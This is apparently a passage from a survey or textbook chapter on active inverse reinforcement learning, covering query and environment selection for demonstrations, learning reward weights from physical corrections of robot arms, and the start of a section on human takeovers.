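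The objection has some force because the Boltzmann model assumes that the human accounts for everything that follows an action. To say which lane to take at the fork, the owner has to know how long each lane is and where the mud is. If they mistakenly believe that both lanes take four steps, they will choose the dry one even if they barely mind mud, and the learner will infer that they dislike mud more than they do. Cohn and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly how the operator thinks the world works.

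A better presentation of the state can supply part of the context. The learner in the driving task represents a state as a list of 68 numerical features, which would mean nothing to most drivers. Cohn and colleagues suggest showing the state as a short simulated video or an annotated picture. Video seems safer for traffic, since a still picture doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving unless their speeds are labelled.

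People need much less help with table setting. The arrangement of the plates shows them nearly everything they have to know, they don't need to predict what happens next, and they can take their time. Context is also less of a problem when the robot asks about its current state and the person has been watching. In Chernova and Veloso's confidence-based autonomy (2009), the robot acts on its own and asks for the right action when it reaches a situation where it is unsure. However, it can't seek out a more informative state elsewhere.

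Action queries are least suitable for tasks where decisions come several times a second and each depends on the one before. For driving, Bajgar and colleagues think it is much more natural for the human to drive in a simulator for a while than to label many unrelated snapshots.

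## Asking for whole demonstrations from chosen starts and in chosen environments

In a driving simulator, the learner can choose the opening scene, such as a slip road in heavy rain, and let the human drive on from there. The human responds with a whole trajectory, and the learner updates its posterior as it would after a series of action queries. The human keeps the context and sees what each action leads to. But the learner controls only the starting state, and much of the demonstration may pass through states where it could already predict the human's actions.

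Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off in small gridworlds with simulated experts. One trajectory gave more information than one single-state answer. But the trajectories averaged about nine steps, and the learner learned more from asking about the same number of separately chosen states. Whole demonstrations are therefore the better choice only if nine consecutive steps are less work for the human than nine separate answers. In a grid with three unknown rewards, the trajectory lost most of its advantage even over a single answer, because one action in the right state gave almost all the information.

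Reinforcement learning agents can also make this kind of query. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) describes an agent that uses its uncertainty about its policy over whole trajectories to decide when to request a demonstration and which one to request.

### How a learner can get stuck in jail

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*, proposed a rule for choosing the start. For each state, the learner averages the expert's action probabilities over the posterior and takes the entropy of the result. The score of a start is the total it expects along the demonstration:

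score(s₀) = expected sum of H(a | s) over the states s that the expert visits

This entropy includes both the learner's uncertainty about the reward and the noise in the expert's choices, and a demonstration can reduce only the uncertainty about the reward. At the first fork, with rewards A and B equally likely and β = 1, the learner gives each lane a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the learner already knew the reward, the entropy would still be 0.84 bits because of the expert's noise. The expected information gain from the answer is therefore only 0.16 bits, as in the worked example.

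Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" in one corner, which has no exit and where all five actions have the same effect. A Boltzmann-rational expert in jail picks each action with probability 1/5, whatever the reward. This randomness gives 2.32 bits of entropy per step, the maximum for five actions, for as long as the demonstration lasts, so the learner requests a demonstration from jail. Every candidate reward makes the resulting trajectory equally probable, so the posterior and the scores stay the same and the learner requests another one there. In the experiment it never learned anything useful, while two rules based on information gain found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 random versions of the task.

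The jail is contrived, but the fault also appeared in an 8 × 8 grid with random rewards and no jail. The action-entropy rule made little progress there after about 50 queries because it kept returning to states where several actions were about equally good.

### Information about the reward, and about mistakes

Reward-EIG removes the expert's noise from the score. It is the expected information gain (EIG) about the reward r from a demonstration τ that starts at s₀:

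Reward-EIG(s₀) = average of [log P(τ | r, s₀) − log P(τ | s₀)]

The learner samples rewards from its posterior and simulates the expert's behaviour under each one. It then compares each simulated trajectory's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability over all the sampled rewards. A start in jail scores 0 because the two probabilities are equal. The workshop experiments used 20 sampled rewards and two trajectories for each. Bajgar and colleagues matched the results of uniform sampling with about half as many simulations by concentrating them on the most promising starts.

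An apprentice does not need all of this information, since it can act well without knowing how bad the lava is. PAC-EIG therefore measures information about the apprentice's mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues show that measuring information about total regret would not work. In their example, a state has three actions. The learner knows that one is worth 0, but not which of the other two is worth 50 and which is worth −100. The action worth 0 has the best expected return, and its regret is 50 in either case. A learner that sought information about its regret would not ask for a demonstration, because it already knows that regret, even though it also knows that one of the other actions is better.

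PAC-EIG avoids this by calculating immediate regret separately for each alternative action a:

R(s, a) = max{0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))}

Here π(s) is the apprentice's action. In the example, R is 50 for one of the risky actions and 0 for the other, so the learner does have something to ask about. It sorts each value into one of three classes:

- "correct" if R(s, a) is 0
- "approximately correct" if R(s, a) is above 0 but below ε(1 − γ)
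- "not correct" if R(s, a) is ε(1 − γ) or more

The threshold includes 1 − γ because small losses add up. A policy that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than ε in total.

To score a start, the learner samples Q-functions from its posterior and classifies every state and alternative action under each one. Samples that produce the same classes form a group. The learner then simulates a demonstration for each sample. The PAC-EIG score is the average difference between a demonstration's log-probability under its sample's group and its log-probability under all the samples. To find the probability under a group, the learner averages the expert's probability for each action across the group and multiplies the averages along the trajectory. This is exact for a single action but approximate for longer demonstrations, because samples in the same group can still differ, and the expert's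 early actions make some of them more likely than others.

While choosing queries, the learner uses a working policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. In the three-action example, this policy takes one of the risky actions, despite an expected return of −25. It would be a bad policy to deploy, but it is a useful hypothesis to test because it has a reasonable chance of being exactly right.

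### A guarantee and its distance from practice

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually produces a policy that is probably approximately correct. Suppose no policy meets the condition yet. The working policy then has a probability of more than δ of losing at least ε overall. A loss that large requires an immediate regret of at least ε(1 − γ) in some state, so with |S| states, at least one has a probability of δ/|S| or more of containing such a mistake. With |A| actions to choose from, the working policy's action in that state also has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being optimal. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so watching the expert there gives an expected gain of at least

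g = δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

The learner's initial uncertainty about the classes is finite. It is at most ln 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1), because there are three classes for each combination of state, apprentice action and alternative. Dividing this uncertainty by the minimum gain per query bounds the expected number of queries:

N ≤ 4 ln 3 × |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

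With 64 states, 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the initial uncertainty is at most 844 and the minimum gain is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, both in natural-logarithm units. The bound is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁰ queries, which would take a person about 900 years to answer at one per second.

The experiments needed far fewer queries. In 16 random versions of a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting states, a variant of PAC-EIG brought the true regret to zero by the 50th query, using single-state answers. The variant weights each state's immediate regret by how often the apprentice visits that state. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, the value-at-risk rule of Brown and colleagues. For this grid, with five actions, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about nine trillion queries, although the theorem covers only the unweighted rule.

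In the 8 × 8 grid, where the task could start anywhere, PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR performed roughly equally well and better than the other rules. Bajgar and colleagues infer that learning about the reward and learning about regret are closely linked in this setting. The way they estimate PAC-EIG may also help explain why it performed similarly to Reward-EIG. The grid has 256 combinations of state and alternative action to classify, and the learner had only 250 samples. Early on, nearly every sample probably forms its own group, which makes the PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG estimates almost the same.

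The bound is loose, and Bajgar and colleagues do not claim otherwise. For a perfect expert (β → ∞), the formula still gives about 930 million queries in the 64-state example, although one answer in each state would be enough to reveal an optimal policy. The bound is therefore no use for planning a study, but it does prove that PAC-EIG cannot stall as the action-entropy rule does, and that the number of queries required grows polynomially, quadrupling when the number of states doubles. The bound also applies to whole demonstrations, since a trajectory from a state includes the expert's action there.

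Even then, "probably" means probable under the learner's own posterior. If the assumed β is wrong, or the prior excludes the true reward, the learner can meet the condition and still have a bad policy. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly.

### When no starting state is enough

Some rewards can't be told apart by demonstrations from any starting state. Suppose one owner of the delivery robot dislikes mud and subtracts 3 for each muddy square. Another doesn't mind mud but subtracts 6 whenever the robot goes straight on at the fork. With a penalty of 1 per step, both owners value the dry lane at −7 and the muddy lane at −10. The fork is the only place with a choice, so their demonstrations look the same wherever the robot starts. This is potential shaping again, with the penalty moved to an earlier point on the same route.

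A small change to the street would separate them. If someone builds a path round the mud that adds two steps, the short lane takes six steps and stays dry. The owner who dislikes mud then values the lane at −6 and takes it, while the other values it at −12 and still takes the long way round.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) worked out how much a learner could gain from choosing tasks freely. In their model, a person has a fixed, unknown reward θ(s) for each state, which might represent courtesy towards pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward R(s), such as a bonus for parking. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two. Amin, Jiang and Singh proved that two versions of θ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, which a learner can remove by setting θ to 0 in one reference state.

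Their proof that a learner can find the rest uses tasks where the reward in the reference state is 0. In every other state, the person can either stay for ever or move to the reference state. If they stay, θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if they leave, it is at most 0. The learner can therefore find θ(s) by binary search, adjusting R(s) from task to task. If θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks locate it to within 0.01.

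The number of tasks does not depend on the number of states, because a demonstration here means the person's complete behaviour, which answers the question for every state at once. If the person gave only one trajectory per task, 100 unknown states would take 700 demonstrations. The result also assumes that the person makes no mistakes and that the learner can create any task.

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner cannot choose. The learner proposes a policy for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. With d features, the learner makes at most

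2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. With two features, such as steps and mud, and ε = 0.1 on their normalised scale, this is 48. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε). The learner may never identify θ, since the same task could come up every day, but in that case it soon stops making mistakes. When the person shows only single trajectories, Amin and colleagues have them start from the state where the learner went wrong. A demonstration from the usual start might never reach that state.

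### Choosing the environment by expected loss

Real learners can rarely invent any task they like, but they may be able to move obstacles or choose from a set of simulators. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner select the environment for each demonstration. For every available environment T, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its posterior. It then picks the environment where even this policy is expected to lose most:

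maximum over T of [minimum over policies π of the expected regret of π in T]

If the two robot owners are equally likely, the original street scores 0, because the dry lane is best for both. With the path round the mud, the long way loses 1 if the owner dislikes mud and nothing otherwise, so its expected regret is 0.5, compared with 2.5 for going straight on. The altered street therefore scores 0.5, and the learner asks for a demonstration there.

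Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner can move only the walls. An expert in a fixed maze always walks to the nearest goal and so never reveals the other two. After three mazes chosen by expected regret, with two demonstrations in each, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava. When the walls of the three mazes were placed randomly, the learner did not find all the goals.

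For larger problems, the learner cannot compute a posterior. Instead, it estimates a reward separately from each environment and looks for the environment where its combined estimate does worst when measured against the separate ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in a continuous maze and with three simulated bodies that had to move under altered gravity and proportions. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The scores below come from environments where the learner had never seen the expert, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

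| Task | Reward from chosen environments | Reward from random environments | Reward from one environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Rewards learned in several environments generally transferred better than rewards learned in one. The evidence that choosing those environments carefully helps is weaker. Random selection scored slightly higher on two of the tasks, and none of the four differences between chosen and random environments exceeded twice its standard error. In Swimmer, the best movements hardly depended on gravity or body shape, and behavioural cloning beat every method that learned a reward.

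### Choosing the environment by missing information

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by asking which parts of the reward the demonstrations so far have left uncertain. Their expert follows a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, with a known coefficient η in place of β. For a choice between two routes whose features differ by Δ, the information from one demonstration is the matrix

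H = η p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

where p is the probability of taking one of the routes. A demonstration is informative about the weights in the direction of Δ, and most informative when the human is nearly undecided.

At the first fork, the dry lane has three more steps and two fewer muddy squares than the muddy lane, so Δ = (3, −2). The dry lane is better by 3 whether the weights are (−1, −3) or (0, −1.5), so no number of demonstrations at this fork can distinguish the two sets of weights. If the dry lane took twelve steps instead of seven, the muddy lane would be better under the first set of weights, but the dry lane would still be better under the second.

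The learner adds up the matrices from its past demonstrations to get a total, H_total. The information gain of an environment P is then

g(P) = maximum over directions v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_total v)

The gain g(P) measures how much one more demonstration in environment P would add in each direction, relative to what the learner already has. After 20 demonstrations in the same environment, that environment's gain is 1/20. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward in P is at most g(P) multiplied by a term that is the same for every environment. The learner therefore requests its next demonstration in the environment with the largest gain, where this guarantee is weakest.

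Since H_P depends on the unknown reward, the learner first cycles through all the environments to get a reliable estimate. After this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions of the reward can be identified from the environments, not on how many environments there are. An environment outside the set may have an extra loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from directions that none of the available environments reveal.

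The method helped most when some environments were much more informative than others. Villin and colleagues created sets of 10 random environments and collected 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert. When all the environments gave the same information, choosing between them did not help. When they were all about equally different, the method behaved much like simply rotating through them. In sets where the differences were uneven, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for information gain without a warm-up, 0.136 with one, 0.165 for the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.196 for rotation.

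In a set of 100 random mazes, information gain without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match rotation's performance with 100. This version performed best, but the theorem does not cover it. Users also cannot compute how long the warm-up should be, so the experiments used a third of the budget for it. With that warm-up, the method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version that had none. The results come from small, finite environments with rewards that are linear in known features and an expert who follows the assumed model.

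The two groups disagree about mazes in which the expert cannot reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such mazes yield no information and count this against random design. Villin and colleagues found that their learner often chose such mazes. If the expert wanders at random through an open maze with blocked goals, the learner can infer that no reachable square is better than the others, and can rule out any reward that would have drawn the expert to a particular square. In the jail of Bajgar and colleagues, the expert also acts at random, but would do so under every candidate reward, so the learner gains no information.

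## Learning from physical corrections of a robot's motion

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table, and its planned path runs close to the edge. A person pushes the arm towards the middle of the table. The robot did not request this correction, and the person chose when, where and how hard to push. The robot has to work out what the push implies about the reward.

Many robots that work near people would learn nothing from a push. They use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it, which is safe, and returns to the path when they let go. If the arm is carrying a mug too close to an edge, the person has to keep pushing until the arm has passed it.

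Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that a robot that treats a push as a disturbance wastes information. The robot chose the best path under its current reward function, so someone who makes the effort to change that path probably wants the robot to have a different reward function. A controller that ignores this in effect models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 0, which makes every push equally likely whatever the person wants.

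### From a push to new reward weights

Bajcsy and colleagues start from a model in which the reward weights w are a hidden part of the state and each push is an observation of them. They treat the push as a Boltzmann-rational choice. This requires Q-values for every candidate set of weights, which the robot cannot compute fast enough while the person is still holding the arm. The robot therefore keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of a full posterior, and compares whole trajectories instead of individual forces.

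To do this, the robot needs to know which trajectory the person had in mind. It takes its planned trajectory ξ_R and bends it in the direction of the push:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U

U lists the human's force at every moment of the trajectory and is zero except at the moment of the push. The constant μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours, so the push shifts a stretch of the path smoothly and leaves the two ends in place.

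The robot then assumes that people prefer trajectories with a high return but would rather not push far to get them:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(w·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

To get an actual probability, the robot has to divide by the sum of this expression over every trajectory the person could have intended. Approximating the sum around the robot's own plan gives

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ≈ exp(w·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

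This step assumes that the plan is already close to the best trajectory, which is least accurate when the robot's reward is badly wrong. The effort term does not contain w, so it drops out of the estimate. With a Gaussian prior of variance α around the initial weights w₀, the most probable weights are those that maximise

[sum of w·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) over all pushes] − ‖w − w₀‖²/(2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule to apply after each push:

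w ← w + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The weights change in proportion to the difference in features, and α acts as a learning rate. The robot then replans its trajectory with the updated weights and continues the task.

As before, the robot maximises the reward w·Φ, so a feature the person dislikes has a negative weight. Suppose the two features are closeness to the edge and tilt of the mug, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with current weights of −0.2 and −1. The planned path has features (0.8, 0.1). The push changes them to (0.5, 0.3), with the tilt increasing because the robot's wrist turned as the arm moved. With α = 1, adding the difference of (−0.3, +0.2) to the current weights gives new weights of (−0.5, −0.8).

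On these two features alone, the person's path was 0.14 worse than the robot's under the old weights and is 0.01 worse under the new ones. Each update improves the person's path relative to the robot's by α times the squared length of the feature difference, which is 0.13 here. The constraint w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0 would require the person's path to score at least as high as the robot's, but the update does not, so the person may have to push again. When the robot plans again, it may find a different path from the person's, one that avoids the edge and keeps the mug level.

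The new weights also affect parts of the path that nobody touched. If the arm has to pass another edge later, it will keep further away from that one too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of this work, compares a robot that learns this way with one that simply adopts the bent path as its new plan. In the simulation, a person wanted the robot to carry coffee around a laptop. The learning robot followed the preferred path on its own after four corrections. Each push changed the other robot's path only locally, and the simulated person had to make more corrections and use more force.

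The approximations seem to worsen performance only slightly, at least in a small problem. In a flat simulated world with only two candidate weights, a robot that tracked the full posterior had a normalised regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the online update. An arm with many features would be a harder test, but the full posterior takes too long to compute in that case.

If nobody pushes the arm, ξ_H and ξ_R are identical and the weights do not change. But someone who watches the arm and leaves it alone is probably satisfied with its motion, and methods that learn from the timing of interventions can use this information.

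### Whether learning saves people effort

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people with technical backgrounds and a seven-joint arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, each time starting with the wrong reward. Participants had to make it hold the cup upright in one task, carry the cup closer to the table in another, and go around a laptop in the third. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control. Because people might disagree about the best path, the researchers chose one, showed it to the participants, and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible.

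With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's behaviour was closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also rated the two robots on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
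| The robot collaborated with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Learning did not make the robot significantly more predictable. A robot that always returns to the same path is easy to understand, even if the path is wrong. One participant reported that the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

The baseline could not learn, so these results show that pushes contain useful information, but not that this method is the best way to extract it. The tasks were also easy to learn, since each had only one wrong weight and participants had just seen the right answer.

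### When one push changes several features

In the worked example, the person only wanted the mug to stay away from the edge, but the correction also changed the weight on tilt from −1 to −0.8, so the robot now penalises tilting the mug less. This unintended learning is hard to avoid with a seven-jointed arm, because someone who pushes one part of it can't easily hold everything else still. The person then has to make further corrections to reverse the unintended changes.

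*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018) addresses this problem by assuming that the person means to change only one feature with each push. Ideally, the robot would calculate how adjusting each weight in turn would change its plan, then choose the weight whose effect best matches the push. Losey and colleagues explain that this is too slow to do during the task. They simplify it by assuming that changing a weight mostly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which requires features on comparable scales.

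In the example, closeness changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.2, so the robot updates only the weight on closeness and ends up with weights of (−0.5, −1). The person can still correct the tilt with another push. But if the wrist had turned further and tilt had changed by 0.4, the robot would have updated only the weight on tilt and learned nothing about the edge.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, both rules performed identically. When the person was noisy and tended to pull the arm towards their own body, they had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight, and 3.56 if it updated one weight at a time.

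Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table because one weight was wrong. In the other, two weights were wrong, so the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using.

- With two wrong weights, updating one at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones, and improved both the height and the angle of the cup in the path the robot had learned.
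- With one wrong weight, the overall accuracy of the final weights did not differ significantly. The angle of the cup was better, but its height, which was what participants were trying to correct, was worse.
- In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction.

Participants felt they had less to undo with the one-at-a-time rule, but they did not use significantly less force or time, and the paths the robot followed were not significantly better overall. The main benefit was a more accurate reward at the end of the harder task. That would matter more if the robot reused the weights for its next task, which the study did not test.

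Both rules assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person is trying to correct. If it does not, it may adjust the wrong weight. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, propose that the robot learn less from corrections that seem irrelevant to its features.

### Corrections that are only slightly better

A push rarely produces the ideal path, but *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that a robot can learn from imperfect corrections. It used coactive learning, in which the robot proposes a trajectory and the human returns one that is slightly better. The update is the same as the one above with α = 1, but the robot uses it to improve its next attempt instead of its current motion.

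In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), a person watches the robot's proposed trajectory in a simulator. They can then choose a better one from the robot's ranked list, drag a point of the path on a screen, or move the real arm by hand while its motors cancel out its weight. All three are easier than giving a full demonstration, which requires the person to set the position of every joint throughout the motion.

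The method comes with a bound on regret. In each round, there is a gap in return between the robot's proposal and the best trajectory. Suppose the human's correction closes at least a fraction q of this gap on average, apart from a shortfall e_t in rounds where it does worse. After T rounds, the average regret is at most of the order of

1/(q√T) + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)/(qT)

If there are no shortfalls, the average regret falls toward zero at a rate of 1/√T, the same as for methods that need optimal demonstrations. Weak corrections only slow learning, though possibly by a lot. If each correction closes a tenth of the gap instead of all of it, the robot needs 100 times as many rounds to reach the same regret bound.

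The second term covers systematic errors. A person who makes random mistakes can still meet the condition on average, but one who tilts the mug every time may cause a shortfall in every round, and then the bound never reaches zero. The result also assumes that the person's preferences are a weighted sum of features the robot knows, and it bounds the reward lost, not the error in the weights.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 tasks at a grocery checkout. Experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how well the learned reward ranked them. An algorithm that received the same kind of feedback but treated every correction as an ideal demonstration performed much worse than their method, even though the researchers had tuned it with hindsight. Its supposedly ideal trajectories increasingly contradicted each other as the corrections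 accumulated.

Some of what the robot learned also carried over to new objects and surroundings. A robot trained on similar tasks performed much better at first than an untrained one, although the untrained robot caught up after enough feedback. The features help because they describe objects by properties such as "fragile", "liquid" or "electronic", so a correction about carrying water over a laptop can also affect how the robot carries coffee past a television.

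### Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know

A robot that stores only its best estimate of each weight can't tell whether it learned that weight from many corrections or guessed it. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of someone who pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The push also moves the cup away from a nearby table, so the robot starts to avoid both, although the person may not mind it crossing the table.

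They replace the fixed learning rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Alongside its estimate, the robot keeps a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related. The update becomes

w ← w + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P ← (I − KH)(P + M)

M accounts for preferences that drift over time, and N accounts for noise in the corrections. H describes how much the features of the person's intended path would change if the weights changed. With a single weight, H = N = 1, M = 0 and P starting at 1, K is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. Each new correction changes the estimate less as the robot becomes more certain of the weight. If the laptop is so far away that its weight makes no difference to the path,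 H is 0 and the robot learns nothing about that weight.

The formula for P does not contain the correction, so the robot can predict, before anyone touches it, how uncertain it will be after being corrected. It can then choose the starting position or virtual scene that will reduce its uncertainty most. This is the same idea as choosing environments for demonstrations, except that the human corrects a proposed path instead of producing one.

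Losey and O'Malley tested this with 48 arrangements of a laptop, a table and the robot's starting position. A program simulated the human and moved one point of the path towards the preferred trajectory in each round. The robot learned faster with the Kalman filter than with the fixed learning rate. Choosing the arrangement helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly. The program's corrections were biased, which violates the filter's assumptions, so the method tolerates some error. However, the robot had only two weights to learn, and no people took part.

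Once the human has stopped giving corrections, the robot can use P to plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate of the weights and the sets of weights one standard deviation away in each direction, then looks for a path that does well in the worst case. A robot that is unsure about the table therefore goes around it. This search is difficult for a real arm, so Losey and O'Malley instead have the robot find the set of weights whose best path has the lowest return and plan for that set alone. The resulting path could still do badly under one of the other sets.

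### Several pushes with one purpose

All of these updates treat each correction as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries between them are heading for the wrong side of the table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but squeezes or stretches the bag. The second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers the first push by itself infers that the person doesn't mind what happens to the bag.

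Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. If ξᵢ is the path after the first i of K corrections, the score under weights w is

D = [sum of a^(K−i) w·Φ(ξᵢ) over i = 1 to K] − b × [sum of the squared forces]

The constant a gives less weight to earlier paths, and b penalises effort. The robot then compares this with D\*, the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under the same weights:

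P(corrections | w) ≈ exp(D − D\*)

If the person cares about the bag, even the best possible sequence briefly squeezes or stretches it, so the first push is not evidence against weights that value the bag. A person who did not care about the bag would have had less reason to make the second push. Finding D\* takes a long search, so the robot runs it in advance for a list of candidate weights.

Nine people each did the grocery task five times with two real arms, and the robot had to infer which of three rewards they had been told to teach. It was correct 82 per cent of the time when it used the sequence of corrections, 53 per cent when it used only the final path, and 31 per cent when it treated the corrections as independent, which is no better than guessing. In a browser experiment with 15 other people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct,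 but much less informative when there were two.

Interpreting corrections together therefore helps most when people cannot fix everything at once. But the true reward was always on the list of candidate rewards, and a longer list would require more computation in advance and make errors more likely.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* combines corrections with other feedback, but a correction usually means changing the robot's motion. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets people change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects in the scene until the motion becomes acceptable.

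If E is the original scene and E′ is the edited one, the difference in features is

Φ(ξ, E′) − Φ(ξ, E)

When a person moves an object instead of correcting the robot's motion, the trajectory ξ is the same in the original and edited scenes, so its length, speed and posture cancel out when the two are compared. Someone who drags the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table edge and make its path longer, so the correction alone doesn't show which change they wanted. If they move the laptop instead, the path stays the same and can't be the reason for the edit. People can also use edits to express preferences that don't involve the robot's motion, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop when both are on the table.

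Some ambiguity remains, because moving the laptop also changes its distance from everything else on the table, and in ordinary use someone might move a laptop to work on it.

Ngui and colleagues use the edits to learn a new feature rather than to update the weight of an existing one. Their system, FERRET, extends Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). In FERL, the human provides a trace by moving the robot from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along the trace. In FERRET, a trace can also consist of an object moving while the robot's path stays the same.

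FERL was compared with three versions of FERRET: a relational model and two graph models. The relational model receives the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop to the left is equivalent to moving the gripper to the right. The graph models have to learn such relationships from the layout of the scene.

| Preference to learn | Result from moving the robot | Result from editing the scene |
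|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All the models learned it | The relational model learned it; the graph models avoided too wide an area; FERL found only small regions above the laptop |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model separated the laptop from the cup | The relational model came close to the true feature; the graph models again avoided too wide an area; FERL failed |
| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | FERL could not tell open from closed cups; the graph models had almost no error for closed cups | Not tested |

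The main evidence for scene edits comes from the second preference. The relational model failed to learn it from robot motion but learned it from edits, so the improvement came from the feedback and not from the network. When the laptop was the only relevant object, edits gave no such advantage and were harder for most of the models to use. The results for open and closed cups came from robot motion, so they are evidence for giving the network information about objects, not for using edits.

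Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves. They plan a user study to find out when people would rather correct the scene than the robot. They have not yet tested whether edits can reveal how much a feature matters. A robot may learn from an edit that it should avoid the laptop, but not how long a detour is worth making. They suggest that people could show this by moving the laptop only until the robot's path becomes just acceptable.

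## Learning from when and how a human takes over

In a takeover, the human takes the controls, does part of the task and then hands control back, whereas a push changes a robot's path for a moment. For example, someone supervising a self-driving car might take the wheel for a few seconds to steer round a parked van. A takeover gives the learner the human's actions, the moment they stepped in, and all the earlier moments when they could have stepped in but didn't.

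### Copying the actions or asking what they imply

The older methods copy the human's actions to address a weakness of behavioural cloning: a small error takes the robot to a state that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes a larger one. In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the robot acts, the human labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the robot trains on the enlarged dataset. This requires the human to be available all the time. HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, lets the human decide when to take over and trains the robot on what they do. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, credit HG-DAgger with reducing the expert's work and collecting data where the robot goes wrong, but point out that the robot's performance still depends on the corrections, which may not be the best possible.

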